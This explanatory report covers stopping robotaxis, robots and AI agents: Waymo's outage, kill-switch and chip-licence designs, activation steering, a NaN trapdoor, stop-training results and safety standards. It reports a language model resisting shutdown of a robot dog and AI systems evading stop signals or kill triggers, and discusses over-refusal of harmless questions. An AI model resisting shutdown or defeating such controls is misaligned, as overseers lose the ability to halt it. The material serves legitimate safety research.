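Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had a different problem three months earlier, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

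At some of these junctions, however, a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice but doesn't take control of the car, whose own software then drives on. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo told California's transport regulator that its cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request.

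The car's cameras, planner and motors therefore all worked, but it stood still because one yes-or-no answer had not arrived. This is almost the opposite of the robot arm that keeps carrying out a stored chunk of commands after its server stops responding. Designers of both need to specify what happens when no reply comes. A drone's failsafe, for example, can switch from holding position to landing after a set time. None of the changes that Waymo has described limits how long a car waits for an answer.

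Such a limit would be difficult to set. If the car crossed anyway after 30 seconds, it would be making alone the decision it had requested help with. It could instead look for a place to pull over, but it might not find one in a gridlocked street.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city transport agency's submission to the same regulator, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

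| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Traffic signals begin to fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
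| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on autonomously. Even if every stop had been at a different dark signal, the stops would have affected fewer than one in four of the 7,000 crossings. Waymo says that not all the stops involved dark signals and that some may have had other causes, such as traffic congestion.

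The driving software has a reasonable record. At most 64 stops needed someone to retrieve the car. But where a car stalls can matter more than how many stall, since a single car across a narrow street may hold up everything behind it, including an ambulance.

The backlog also cannot explain every obstruction, because firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes. Waymo says requests arrived faster than its assistants could answer them, whereas early speculation centred on a loss of mobile service, which would have kept cars from reaching the assistants at all. The company has not published how many assistants were working or how long the longest waits were, so outsiders can't check how much of the delay the backlog explains.

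### How a backlog grows

A small remote assistance team can serve a large fleet because cars usually need help at different times. If each of 829 cars needed 30 seconds of an assistant's attention every hour, seven people working continuously could handle them all. But they would need about 20 minutes to respond if a third of the cars needed help within the same minute.

A sustained overload is worse. If requests arrive at a rate λ and the assistants can answer them at a rate μ, a request made t minutes after the overload begins has to wait about

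W = t(λ/μ − 1)

minutes. With 20% more requests than the assistants can handle, the wait after 55 minutes is 11 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests from other junctions. But it also assumes that every answer frees a car. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant could clear a car that had nowhere to go. The assistants may have to deal with the cars at the front of a jam first, whatever order the requests came in.

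Waymo was also receiving calls from people while its cars were requesting help. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. Most of that time was spent on hold, according to SFMTA, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. An emergency that leads cars to request help also leads firefighters, passengers and the mayor to call the company, so a telephone line is a poor backup for an overloaded assistance desk.

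SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency says these figures are probably too low, because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, but the city's records show at least four.

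Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The software did contribute by making the cars wait for confirmation, but Waymo had introduced those checks during its early deployment, when a small team could answer requests from a small fleet, and kept them as the fleet grew.

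The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they may help less in an earthquake or a fire, when the cars could send requests about rubble, smoke or closed roads instead.

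### A whole fleet at once

Companies can keep spare parts, recovery crews and remote assistants for failures that happen one at a time. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls independently once every 1,000 hours, the company handles about one stalled car an hour. A fault in a system that all the cars share can stall a hundred of them in minutes. A second computer in each car helps if the first one breaks, but not if both run the same faulty update or wait for the same overloaded remote-assistance desk. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes the vulnerability of robotaxi fleets to such centralized systems.

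A working kill switch could produce a result much like Wuhan if an operator, or an authority with the legal power, told every car in a city to stop at once and each one braked in its lane. Stopping them this way could be the right choice if the cars were attacking people or had been taken over by someone who meant to crash them. For a less urgent fault, it would be better to withdraw permission to start new trips, have each car pull over, and stagger the stops so that the cars don't all need the same kerb space at once.

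Waymo did something close to this in San Francisco. It suspended rides, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. But suspending rides did not immediately clear the streets. The city's reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension. Some may have concerned cars that had stalled earlier, and others cars that were struggling to return through the same dark junctions.

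A stopped electric car that keeps its computers running also uses up energy it may need to get out of the way. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A fleet's stopping plan therefore needs to leave each car enough charge for a last short drive, or give people on the spot a way to move a dead one.

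At the moment, public employees often have to deal with the stopped cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that these workers were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Gioino. Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA has asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises to test them. An exercise could show, for example, whether a hundred cars told to pull over can all find somewhere to go, which a test of a single car can't.

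China has drafted a mandatory national standard that would require an automated driving system to handle the situation with its own onboard resources when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to ifeng's July article. Under that rule, a car could not wait indefinitely at a dark junction for a remote answer. The rule would have prevented the Wuhan stops only if a lost connection caused them, because a car cannot fall back on its own driving software if that software has failed.

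## What does it take to disable the internal processing?

A robot that runs its model on board can keep working after its owner cuts the network. To stop the model, someone has to halt its computation or alter its activations. Neither acts directly on the motors, so what the robot does next depends on what the motor controller receives afterwards.

### Ending the program

On Linux, the operating system of many robots, an operator can ask a program to stop or force it to. A program that is asked to stop can run some final instructions before it exits, such as a command that brings the robot's arm to rest. A forced kill skips those instructions and leaves the program's last command in effect. A frozen program doesn't respond to a request, so supervising software usually sends the request, waits, and then forces the program to stop. If it waits ten seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10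 m.

The same supervising software can undo the halt. Developers often set it to restart any program that crashes, so an operator who kills the model may see the robot pause and then carry on. If the model runs as a server with a separate client program, as in openpi, the client still has the rest of an action chunk to execute.

All of this relies on the operating system, which may itself be frozen or compromised. Cutting power to the processor removes that dependence, but the effect depends on which programs run on that processor. If the neural network and the balance controller run on separate computers, a relay can disconnect the network's computer while the balance controller brings the robot to a standing stop. If they share a computer, cutting its power makes a humanoid fall.

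### A trigger on the chip

A switch built into the processor could halt the model without cutting the power. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, presents a design for a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large neural networks. A small circuit watches the data that the chip writes to memory and waits for a 64-byte message from a trusted monitor outside the chip. The circuit sits behind the chip's caches, where neither the operating system nor the running model can detect it.

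When a message arrives, the circuit authenticates it with a secret key stored on the chip and checks a counter so that an attacker can't reuse a recorded message. If the message passes, the circuit disables the computation or slows it down. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at one billion cycles per second. By comparison, even a joint controller that updates 1,000 times a second has 1,000 microseconds between commands. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of the chip's area.

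Forzani verified the logic in hardware description code for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. This is good evidence that the authentication and the counter work as intended in those designs, but little evidence that they would work in a commercial chip, which is far more complex. The switch is also a toggle. If every valid message reverses its state, a second supervisor's stop command could undo the first's, so a robot would need separate messages for "off" and "on".

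Forzani also tried hiding the trigger in ordinary sentences, which the chip can decode only by running a full language model. He found that statistical analysis could pick out these sentences and that decoding them left a recognisable pattern of activity on the chip. A system trying to avoid shutdown might therefore learn to filter out such sentences.

Deciding to use the switch is likely to take far longer than the switch takes to act. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure for its software agents, a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic's monitoring caught only 8 of 40 simulated attacks in every one of ten trials. A switch that acts in microseconds won't protect someone in front of a robot if the decision takes half an hour or the monitor misses the problem.

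In another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) slows a GPU by cutting off banks of its shared memory while it runs. This makes sense for a software agent, which can do less harm if it runs more slowly. But a slowed robot may be more dangerous than a stopped one, because it acts on older images. Google's first on-device robot model took 250 milliseconds to go from perception to action. At a quarter of the speed, it would take a second, and a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel a metre before it responded to a person in its way. Commands would still arrive, so a watchdog with a long time limit might not trip.

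### Chips that need a licence

Under the operating licence that CNAS (2024) proposed, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, so an authority can stop it by letting the licence expire. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) says that a government or an international regulator could issue the licences and renew them periodically. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the proposal, suggested that a developer might first have to show that a model had passed a safety test.

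*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that lets a chip do a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. When the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets another licence.

Early off-switches might not need new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argues that changing the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could be enough. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 already has the security features this requires, although someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat a firmware lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design with thousands of security blocks spread through the chip, each of which disables a piece of essential logic until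 it receives authorisation. An attacker would have to bypass a great many of them, but manufacturers would need years to design such chips and longer to replace the existing ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

For a robot, a licence has the same weakness as a self-contained access token, because the chip keeps working until the licence runs out. A licence that counts operations will also often run out while the robot is moving, because the chip uses up its allowance only when the model is computing. The robot's software could avoid this by checking the remaining allowance before each new task.

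CNAS's plan for a gradual introduction concerns chips in data centres. Robots that depend on a remote model would lose their server when a licence expired, but a robot with its own processor would be unaffected unless that processor had the same lock. If it did, whoever issued the licences could disable every such robot at once. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve the use of a chip. If there are three bodies and all must approve, any one of them can stop the robots by withholding its approval, but if two approvals are enough, no single body can.

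### Redirecting a network's internal state

Altering the activations leaves the chip running. At each layer, they form a long list of numbers, which mathematicians treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can record these points while the model shows a certain behaviour and while it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

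Here h is the list of activations and v is a direction associated with the behaviour. Projecting a new h onto v gives an estimate of how strongly the behaviour is present. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α gives a stronger push, and a negative one pushes away from the behaviour.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies this to models that guide a robot using a camera and written instructions. The models reasoned in words before choosing a movement 12% of the time on familiar images and 3% of the time when the images looked different. Adding a vector for reasoning raised the rate to between 20% and 100% in four settings. Random vectors left it at 3% or below, so the increase came from the reasoning vector's direction and not merely from disturbing the network.

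The vector also worked on a real robot, significantly improving its success rate in more than 40 trials across eight scenes. An operator triggered the push once the robot had committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop. The paper leaves it to future research to make the system recognise a failure and trigger the push itself.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) extends activation editing to groups of robots. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) instead intervene in the output of models that represent movements as a series of symbols called action tokens. They want the user to guide the robot without overriding it. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) groups activation steering, guardrails on actions, and predictors of failure together as ways to make robots more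 reliable. None of these methods gives an operator a command that stops the robot.

A 2024 method for language models, called circuit breakers, comes closer to interrupting harmful behavior from within. It retrains a model so that its internal state is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text, which tends to turn the output into nonsense. This is harmless when the output is only shown on a screen, but a robot would try to carry it out.

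### A trap in the arithmetic

*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Self-Destruct, a method that makes the model's calculation fail by exploiting the limited range of numbers that computers use. In BF16, a common format for language models, the largest number is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. Anything larger becomes infinity, and calculations with infinity usually produce NaN, short for "not a number".

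The trap is in a single attention head, a component that scores how much each word in a text should draw on the others. The head turns each word's activations into two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and multiplies queries by keys to get the scores. Katz and colleagues recorded the activations for 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts. Among the directions in which the harmless activations were close to zero, they selected those in which the harmful activations were largest. They then multiplied these directions by a very large number and added them, as an extra matrix W′, to the weights that produce the queries and keys.

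For a harmless prompt, hW′ is close to zero and the head works almost as before. For a harmful one, the query and the key each grow to around 1.8 × 10¹⁹, the square root of the largest number. Each still fits the format, but their product exceeds it:

(q + q′) · (k + k′) > 3.39 × 10³⁸

The resulting NaN values spread through the remaining layers and reach the output, usually before the model has written its first word.

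Katz and colleagues tested ten models from five families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used four sets of attack prompts and four sets of ordinary questions, and another language model judged whether each attack succeeded. The table averages their results for some of these models.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
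| Mistral-7B | 44.8% → 8.3% | 0.5% → 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% → 6.3% | 2.0% → 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 4.3% | 0% → 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% → 11.8% | 0% → 0.5% |

Across all ten models, the average success rate of the attacks fell from about 20% to 6%, with no extra computation. Katz and colleagues write that their method had the lowest attack success rate on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, but their table shows that a simpler defence also did better on Falcon3-7B. Some other figures in their text also differ from those in the table. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 5.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B but rose by almost 18 for Falcon3-7B. There is no obvious reason why a safety trap would cause such a rise, so perhaps the scoring was sensitive to how the model formatted its answers.

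The trap also makes a model impossible to retrain. Every attempt at fine-tuning failed at the first step, even on harmless data. Katz and colleagues count this as protection against tampering, but it would be a nuisance for an owner who wanted to teach a robot a new task. The trap's values are enormously larger than the neighbouring values, so someone with access to the weights can easily find them and set them to zero.

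False alarms would matter more on a robot than in a chat. A robot that queries its model twice a second makes 1,000 requests in a little over eight minutes, so false alarms on even one request in 1,000 would halt it several times an hour. Katz and colleagues also did not test the compressed number formats that developers often use to fit a model onto a small onboard computer.

A variant of the trap that responds to a passphrase looks more useful for robots. Katz and colleagues designed it to identify copied models, and it distinguished prompts with and without the phrase almost perfectly on Gemma-2-2B and nearly as well on Qwen2.5-3B. An operator could in principle use such a phrase to halt a model that would ignore an instruction to stop. But anyone who overheard the phrase could also halt the robot, and nobody has reported trying this on a physical robot.

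### Stopping a robot halfway through a task

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot model has to abandon a task it has already begun. All their tests were in simulation. They started with models that could do a range of tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, and used several methods to retrain copies to give up one task. The original model then began the forbidden task, and a retrained copy took over, either soon after the gripper closed or about halfway between that point and the end of the task.

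One of the methods, RMU, trains the model to shift its internal activations toward a random direction on the forbidden task and keep them as they were on other tasks. Another, gradient ascent, trains the model to get the forbidden task wrong. Refusal training teaches the model to return the arm to its home position. Liu and colleagues' own method, SAFI, teaches it to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is.

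| Method | Forbidden task completed after takeover | Physical incidents | Runs with commands at the controller's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% |
| RMU | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Most physical incidents are dropped or fallen objects. The count for the original model is misleading because it includes items the robot dropped into a basket as part of the task. But incidents also occurred when the robot failed to finish. In one group of tasks, RMU prevented completion in about 26% of runs, and in a third of those the robot dropped an object or knocked one down.

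This result may understate how well RMU works. RMU was still improving when training ended, and in a separate test, where an object in view triggered a hidden attack, it stopped every attack without an incident. But redirecting the internal state only removes a behaviour, without specifying what the robot should do instead. There is no reason to expect a random direction to correspond to holding a bottle upright.

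A test that begins with the robot at rest can miss a failure to stop mid-task. The model with refusal training never turned on a stove when it controlled the robot from the start, but did so in 97.5% to 100% of runs when it took over with the task under way. SAFI failed in a similar way when Liu and colleagues trained it to hold still only in situations before the gripper closed, and the robot completed the forbidden task in almost every run after takeover. The models learned to stop only in the kinds of situation where they had been trained to stop.

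SAFI's hold also weakened over time. In one set of runs, doubling the observation period raised the share of completed tasks from 6.9% to 9.4% and increased the drift of the object in the gripper from 4.8 to 6.6 cm. A short script that commanded no movement had an average drift of 1.3 cm, compared with 3.1 cm for the trained model. The comparison favours the script, since Liu and colleagues chose only tasks for which it worked. But where holding still is safe, a simple program below the model can apparently do it at least as well as the model.

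### What the motor controller receives

Halting or altering the model can leave the motor controller with several kinds of input. The table shows the likely result for each if the designers have provided no fallback.

| What arrives | How it can happen | What the robot does | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Killed program, unpowered chip, expired licence | Joints hold the last position; wheels keep the last speed | A limit on the age of commands |
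| The same command repeatedly | A fault in the model's output | Holds still or keeps moving in one direction | Limits on distance, speed and force |
| A refusal in words | A planning model declines the task | Perhaps nothing, perhaps an unrelated task | A separate stop message that ordinary code interprets |
| Invalid numbers | Overflow, as in Self-Destruct | Depends on the software and the processor | A check that rejects anything outside the valid range |
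| Valid but extreme numbers | Training that only discourages a task | Moves at full speed | Lower speed limits and a person detector |

Self-Destruct could produce the first, second or fourth of these, depending on the software around the model. Katz and colleagues observed that if the program picks each word at random by probability, NaN values cause an error and the model produces no text. If the program always picks the most probable word, it repeats the same one, as when Llama-3 wrote only exclamation marks.

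In a robot model that outputs its movements as action tokens, the same fault could repeat one movement indefinitely. If the token stands for a position, the arm goes there and stays. If it stands for a 5 mm step to the left and the robot takes 20 steps a second, the arm moves left at 10 cm/s until something stops it. A watchdog would not trip, because each new command arrives on time. If the repeated token has no movement assigned to it, the result depends on how the developer's code handles an unknown symbol.

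Models with a continuous output would pass the NaN values on directly. In the joint rule given in the first section, a target of NaN produces a torque of NaN. A safety check may fail to catch this, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Code that reads "if the torque is above the limit, reduce it to the limit" lets NaN through, while code that reads "accept the torque only if it lies between the limits" rejects it. If the NaN is later converted to a whole number, PC processors typically turn it into the most negative number available, which could make the joint push with full force, while ARM processors turn it into zero, which could make the joint go limp.

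A refusal in words may not stop a robot when one model gives instructions to another. Suppose a planning model declines a task and the software forwards its refusal to the model that moves the arm. The second model treats the refusal as another instruction, and the evidence below suggests that it would probably move the arm.

A check for valid numbers isn't enough, as Liu and colleagues' tests of gradient ascent show. The robot usually failed at the forbidden task, as intended, but in every run its commands repeatedly reached the limits of what the controller would accept. The controller clipped these commands to legal values, and the arm carried them out.

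### Asking the model to stop

The last option is to tell the model to stop and rely on it to comply. Robot models are often bad at this because their training contains few examples of doing nothing. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six versions of robot models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. All six moved the arm in every run, so erasing a robot's instructions is not a way to stop it. Five of them also completed a task nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94% of runs.

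Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six models. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but the failure fits their explanation that these models use the instruction to choose a task, not to decide whether to start. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model moved even when the instruction described an impossible task, and completed a different task in 61% to 73% of those runs.

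Two other remedies worked better. The first was code outside the model that ran before the robot moved. It compared the model's proposed actions for the given instruction with its proposed actions for an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five of the six versions on inputs that contained no task, and the held arm moved by a few millimetres at most. The second was to retrain a model on examples of holding still. The retrained models no longer touched anything when they had no task, but only one of three reliably kept its arm in place. Both remedies concern starting a task, so they would not help an operator interrupt one.

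General-purpose language models understand a request to stop much better, but they don't always act on it. KILLBENCH, Lee and colleagues' test of web agents from the first section, contains 550 malicious requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or probing a website for weaknesses. The researchers ran them with ordinary agents, agents that also process images, agents told in advance to ignore stop signals, and an agent with its safety training removed. The stop signal always appeared on the second web page the agent visited.

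They compared four signals: a direct instruction, a legal warning, a string of characters that a computer had optimised against a different model, and AutoGuard, a text selected by trial and error to lead the model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. In the table, an agent counts as halted only if it stopped on meeting the signal, before doing any harm. The table excludes agents that had already refused the task on their own. The last column comes from a separate test of 250 harmless tasks on one model, GPT-5.2.

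| Signal | Harmful agents halted, on average | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct instruction | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The averages combine models that responded very differently. Across all four signals, GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of cases and Gemma4 in 8.9%. The best single result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard on a version of Grok-4.3 that could process images. Telling an ordinary Grok-4.3 agent in advance to ignore such signals cut AutoGuard's success rate from 71% to 31%, counting all trials. The legal warning halted 73% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents but almost none of those without safety training. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences between signals, like the one between AutoGuard and the direct instruction, may be due to chance.

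They regard the effect on harmless agents as a serious flaw, since a website that used these signals would also drive away legitimate visitors. For an emergency stop, which should halt a robot whatever it is doing, this flaw matters less than the success rate. Even the best result means that about one attempt in 53 fails, which is too many for an emergency stop. KILLBENCH tested web agents, so the rates for a language model controlling a robot could differ.

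In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

### Hardware outside the model's reach

A stop that must override the model's output, or work even if the model tries to avoid it, needs a path that the model can't influence. The button's signal should not pass through the computer that runs the model, and the model should not be able to alter the code that responds to the signal, even through another program. The stop also needs its own power supply, because a safety controller that shares one with the AI computer may fail when somebody cuts that computer's power.

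A circuit that triggers Safe Torque Off and lets the brakes close is enough for an arm bolted to the floor, whether the model outputs nothing, repeats the same output or produces NaN. A humanoid's independent hardware also needs a second processor, with its own access to the joint and tilt sensors, that can make the robot stand still or kneel without input from the model.

Owners can test part of this themselves with the robot on a support frame. In one trial, they can freeze the model's program, and in another, disconnect the AI computer while the robot is moving. Each time, they can check whether the stop button still works. A robot that passes both tests might still respond badly to commands that are valid but wrong, so a third trial should send the motor controller extreme and invalid numbers at low power. If the robot fails any of these tests, disabling its model is not yet a safe way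 to stop it.

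## What do technical standards say about losing control authority in mid-task?

After testing a robot's stop functions, an owner usually uses technical standards to decide whether the results are good enough. Manufacturers, users and safety authorities write these standards together, mostly through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. Both organizations sell the full texts and make only parts free to read, such as the introduction, scope and list of clauses.

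These standards were written for factory machines, control systems and cars, so applying them to a robot that loses its credential while carrying a box takes some interpretation.

### A stop that needs no permission

ISO 13850 contains the general rules for emergency stops. Its 2006 edition, *Safety of machinery*, defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and that a single human action triggers. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. ISO replaced this edition in 2015, and the current edition may word this differently.

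Okta's procedure for disabling an AI agent takes at least three steps, and a watchdog trips without any human action, so neither is an emergency stop under this definition. Both can be useful additions, but the machine still needs an emergency stop.

The requirement that an emergency stop be available at all times also rules out some designs. A stop button on the screen of an operator's tablet works only while the tablet has a charged battery, a working link and a valid credential, so it can't be the robot's only emergency stop.

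Such a button can even make things worse. When people can disconnect an emergency stop, as with the portable units used to program robots, ISO warns designers to avoid confusion between active and inactive control devices. A tablet whose account the owner has just disabled may still show a red stop symbol, and in an emergency someone may press it several times before looking for another button. The tablet's software could prevent this by removing the symbol as soon as the tablet loses its connection or its authority.

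After an emergency stop, no start command may take effect until someone has reset the stop by hand. This protects, for example, a technician kneeling beside a stopped robot while the warehouse's fleet software keeps trying to assign it the next order. Revoking a credential does not protect her by itself, because if the owner restores the account, the robot may accept the next order and start moving.

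The manufacturer could copy the rule and require a manual reset after every revocation. Resetting one robot takes little work, but if the token issuer goes down for a few minutes and a hundred robots lose their authority, staff would need an hour and 40 minutes to reset them at a minute each. It would be better to require a manual reset only after a deliberate revocation and let robots resume by themselves after an outage, provided the service signals which of the two has happened.

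ISO also requires that the emergency stop not impair any means of releasing a trapped person. The earlier discussion of permissions suggested a separate credential for recovering a stopped robot, but no one should need a credential to free a person from its grip by hand.

The 2006 edition exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The exemption depends on whether any kind of emergency stop would help, so a humanoid's manufacturer may not be able to claim it just because the robot falls when its power is cut. Digit's category 1 stop suggests that an emergency stop can help on a humanoid.

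### Ending a task without dropping the load

In February 2025, ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The free preview of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), lists separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops, power loss, communications and restarting. The clause titles don't show what a robot must do when its communication fails. This edition also adds a clause on cybersecurity, limited to security that affects the robot's safety.

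Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee, describes the normal stop in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* as a safety function for ordinary occasions, such as the end of a shift. The robot should stop safely, for example without unintentionally releasing its load. A normal stop should also discourage operators from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

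A normal stop is close to what an owner wants from a revocation mid-task. If a failed token triggered a normal stop, Digit could follow a routine designed and tested with a load, instead of being left holding its box. Umbreit doesn't mention credentials, so the manufacturer would have to add this trigger.

The standard also covers a case in which withdrawing permission does stop the robot. A technician working close to an arm may hold an enabling switch, and the arm can move only while she holds it. Letting go triggers a protective stop. The table shows the default reliability that Part 2 assigns to this function and three others, according to IBF Solutions.

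| Safety function | Intended result | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous machine functions cease | c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions assigned to the protective device cease | d |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | d |

Level c permits up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, three times as many as level d. The emergency stop has the lowest requirement because it is only a backup for automatic safeguards. Manufacturers can exceed the default, and Doosan's emergency stop is two levels above it. A designer may also choose a lower level after a more thorough risk assessment, which requires more documentation. The 2011 edition generally required level d for all safety-related control functions.

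To protect people as reliably as an enabling switch, credential revocation would have to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, including failures of the issuer's servers, the internet connection and the program that checks the token. In Leon's tests, deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes, which shows how far an ordinary cloud service can be from this standard. A designer can reasonably use revocation to trigger a safety function, but should not count the revocation itself as a safety function.

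The 250 mm/s limit is a useful reference for the robot's speed afterwards. A robot moving at that speed stops within about 4 cm, given the delay and braking assumed in the first stopping example. The routine suggested earlier for setting down a load would stay below the limit, since it moves at no more than 200 mm/s.

### When a security measure is the hazard

A related rule appears in IEC 62443, a series of standards on protecting the computers that control factories, power stations and other plants from attack. CENELEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019), the European edition of Part 3-3, warns in its introduction that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures. It adds that security measures from office computing, as companies often deploy them, can cause such a loss.

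The effect of locking an account depends on what the system protects. Locking an office account after a suspected break-in keeps information safe and delays an employee's work, but locking the account that controls a furnace may leave nobody able to shut the furnace down.

The introduction uses "should", which marks a recommendation in standards, while "shall" marks a requirement. Part 3-3 also has a clause titled "Support of essential functions" among the constraints that apply to its security requirements as a whole. A draft amendment to Part 4-2, which covers individual components, uses firmer wording. Under CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), which was out for consultation in February, a component intended for a larger system "shall adhere" to constraints that protect the system's essential functions.

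For a robot, this limits what a revocation may switch off. The owner or manufacturer first has to decide which functions are essential, which CENELEC treats as a key part of the risk assessment. For Digit, they would surely include balancing, detecting people, holding the box, putting it down and obeying the stop button. Taking new orders and downloading software are not essential in the same way. The introduction allows a security measure to cause the temporary loss of a non-essential function, so a revocation could block new orders and downloads and leave the essential functions running. This is much the same division as the one between permission to start work and permission to finish safely.

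However, the word "essential" can be read too broadly. CENELEC names the continued operation of the plant, even in a degraded mode, as one of the goals of industrial security. A warehouse manager could argue that carrying boxes is essential because no orders would leave the building without it. Revoking control authority could then hardly stop a robot. The risk assessment needs to separate the functions needed for people's safety from those needed only for the business.

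The draft amendment to Part 4-2 also gives guidance on several ways a login can interfere. The most direct guidance is that identification and authentication must not prevent local emergency actions. A stop button on the robot's body that required a PIN would plainly conflict with this.

This guidance has two weaknesses. First, it appears in the explanation of a requirement that components identify each other, but the criteria for passing that requirement check only the identification. They don't require an evaluator to test a robot's stop button with an expired certificate installed, although the broader rule on essential functions might lead to such a test. Second, the guidance protects only "local" actions, so it is unclear whether a robot should obey a stop command sent from another building with an expired certificate.

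Lockouts after failed logins cause a similar problem. To prevent password guessing, the draft requires components with a login to limit failed attempts, then deny access for a time or until an administrator unlocks the account. But CENELEC advises against automatic lockouts where operators have to respond immediately in an emergency. Suppose an operator sees Digit walking toward a colleague, mistypes her PIN several times and is locked out for ten minutes. If the tablet's stop command is behind the same login, she can't use it to stop the robot.

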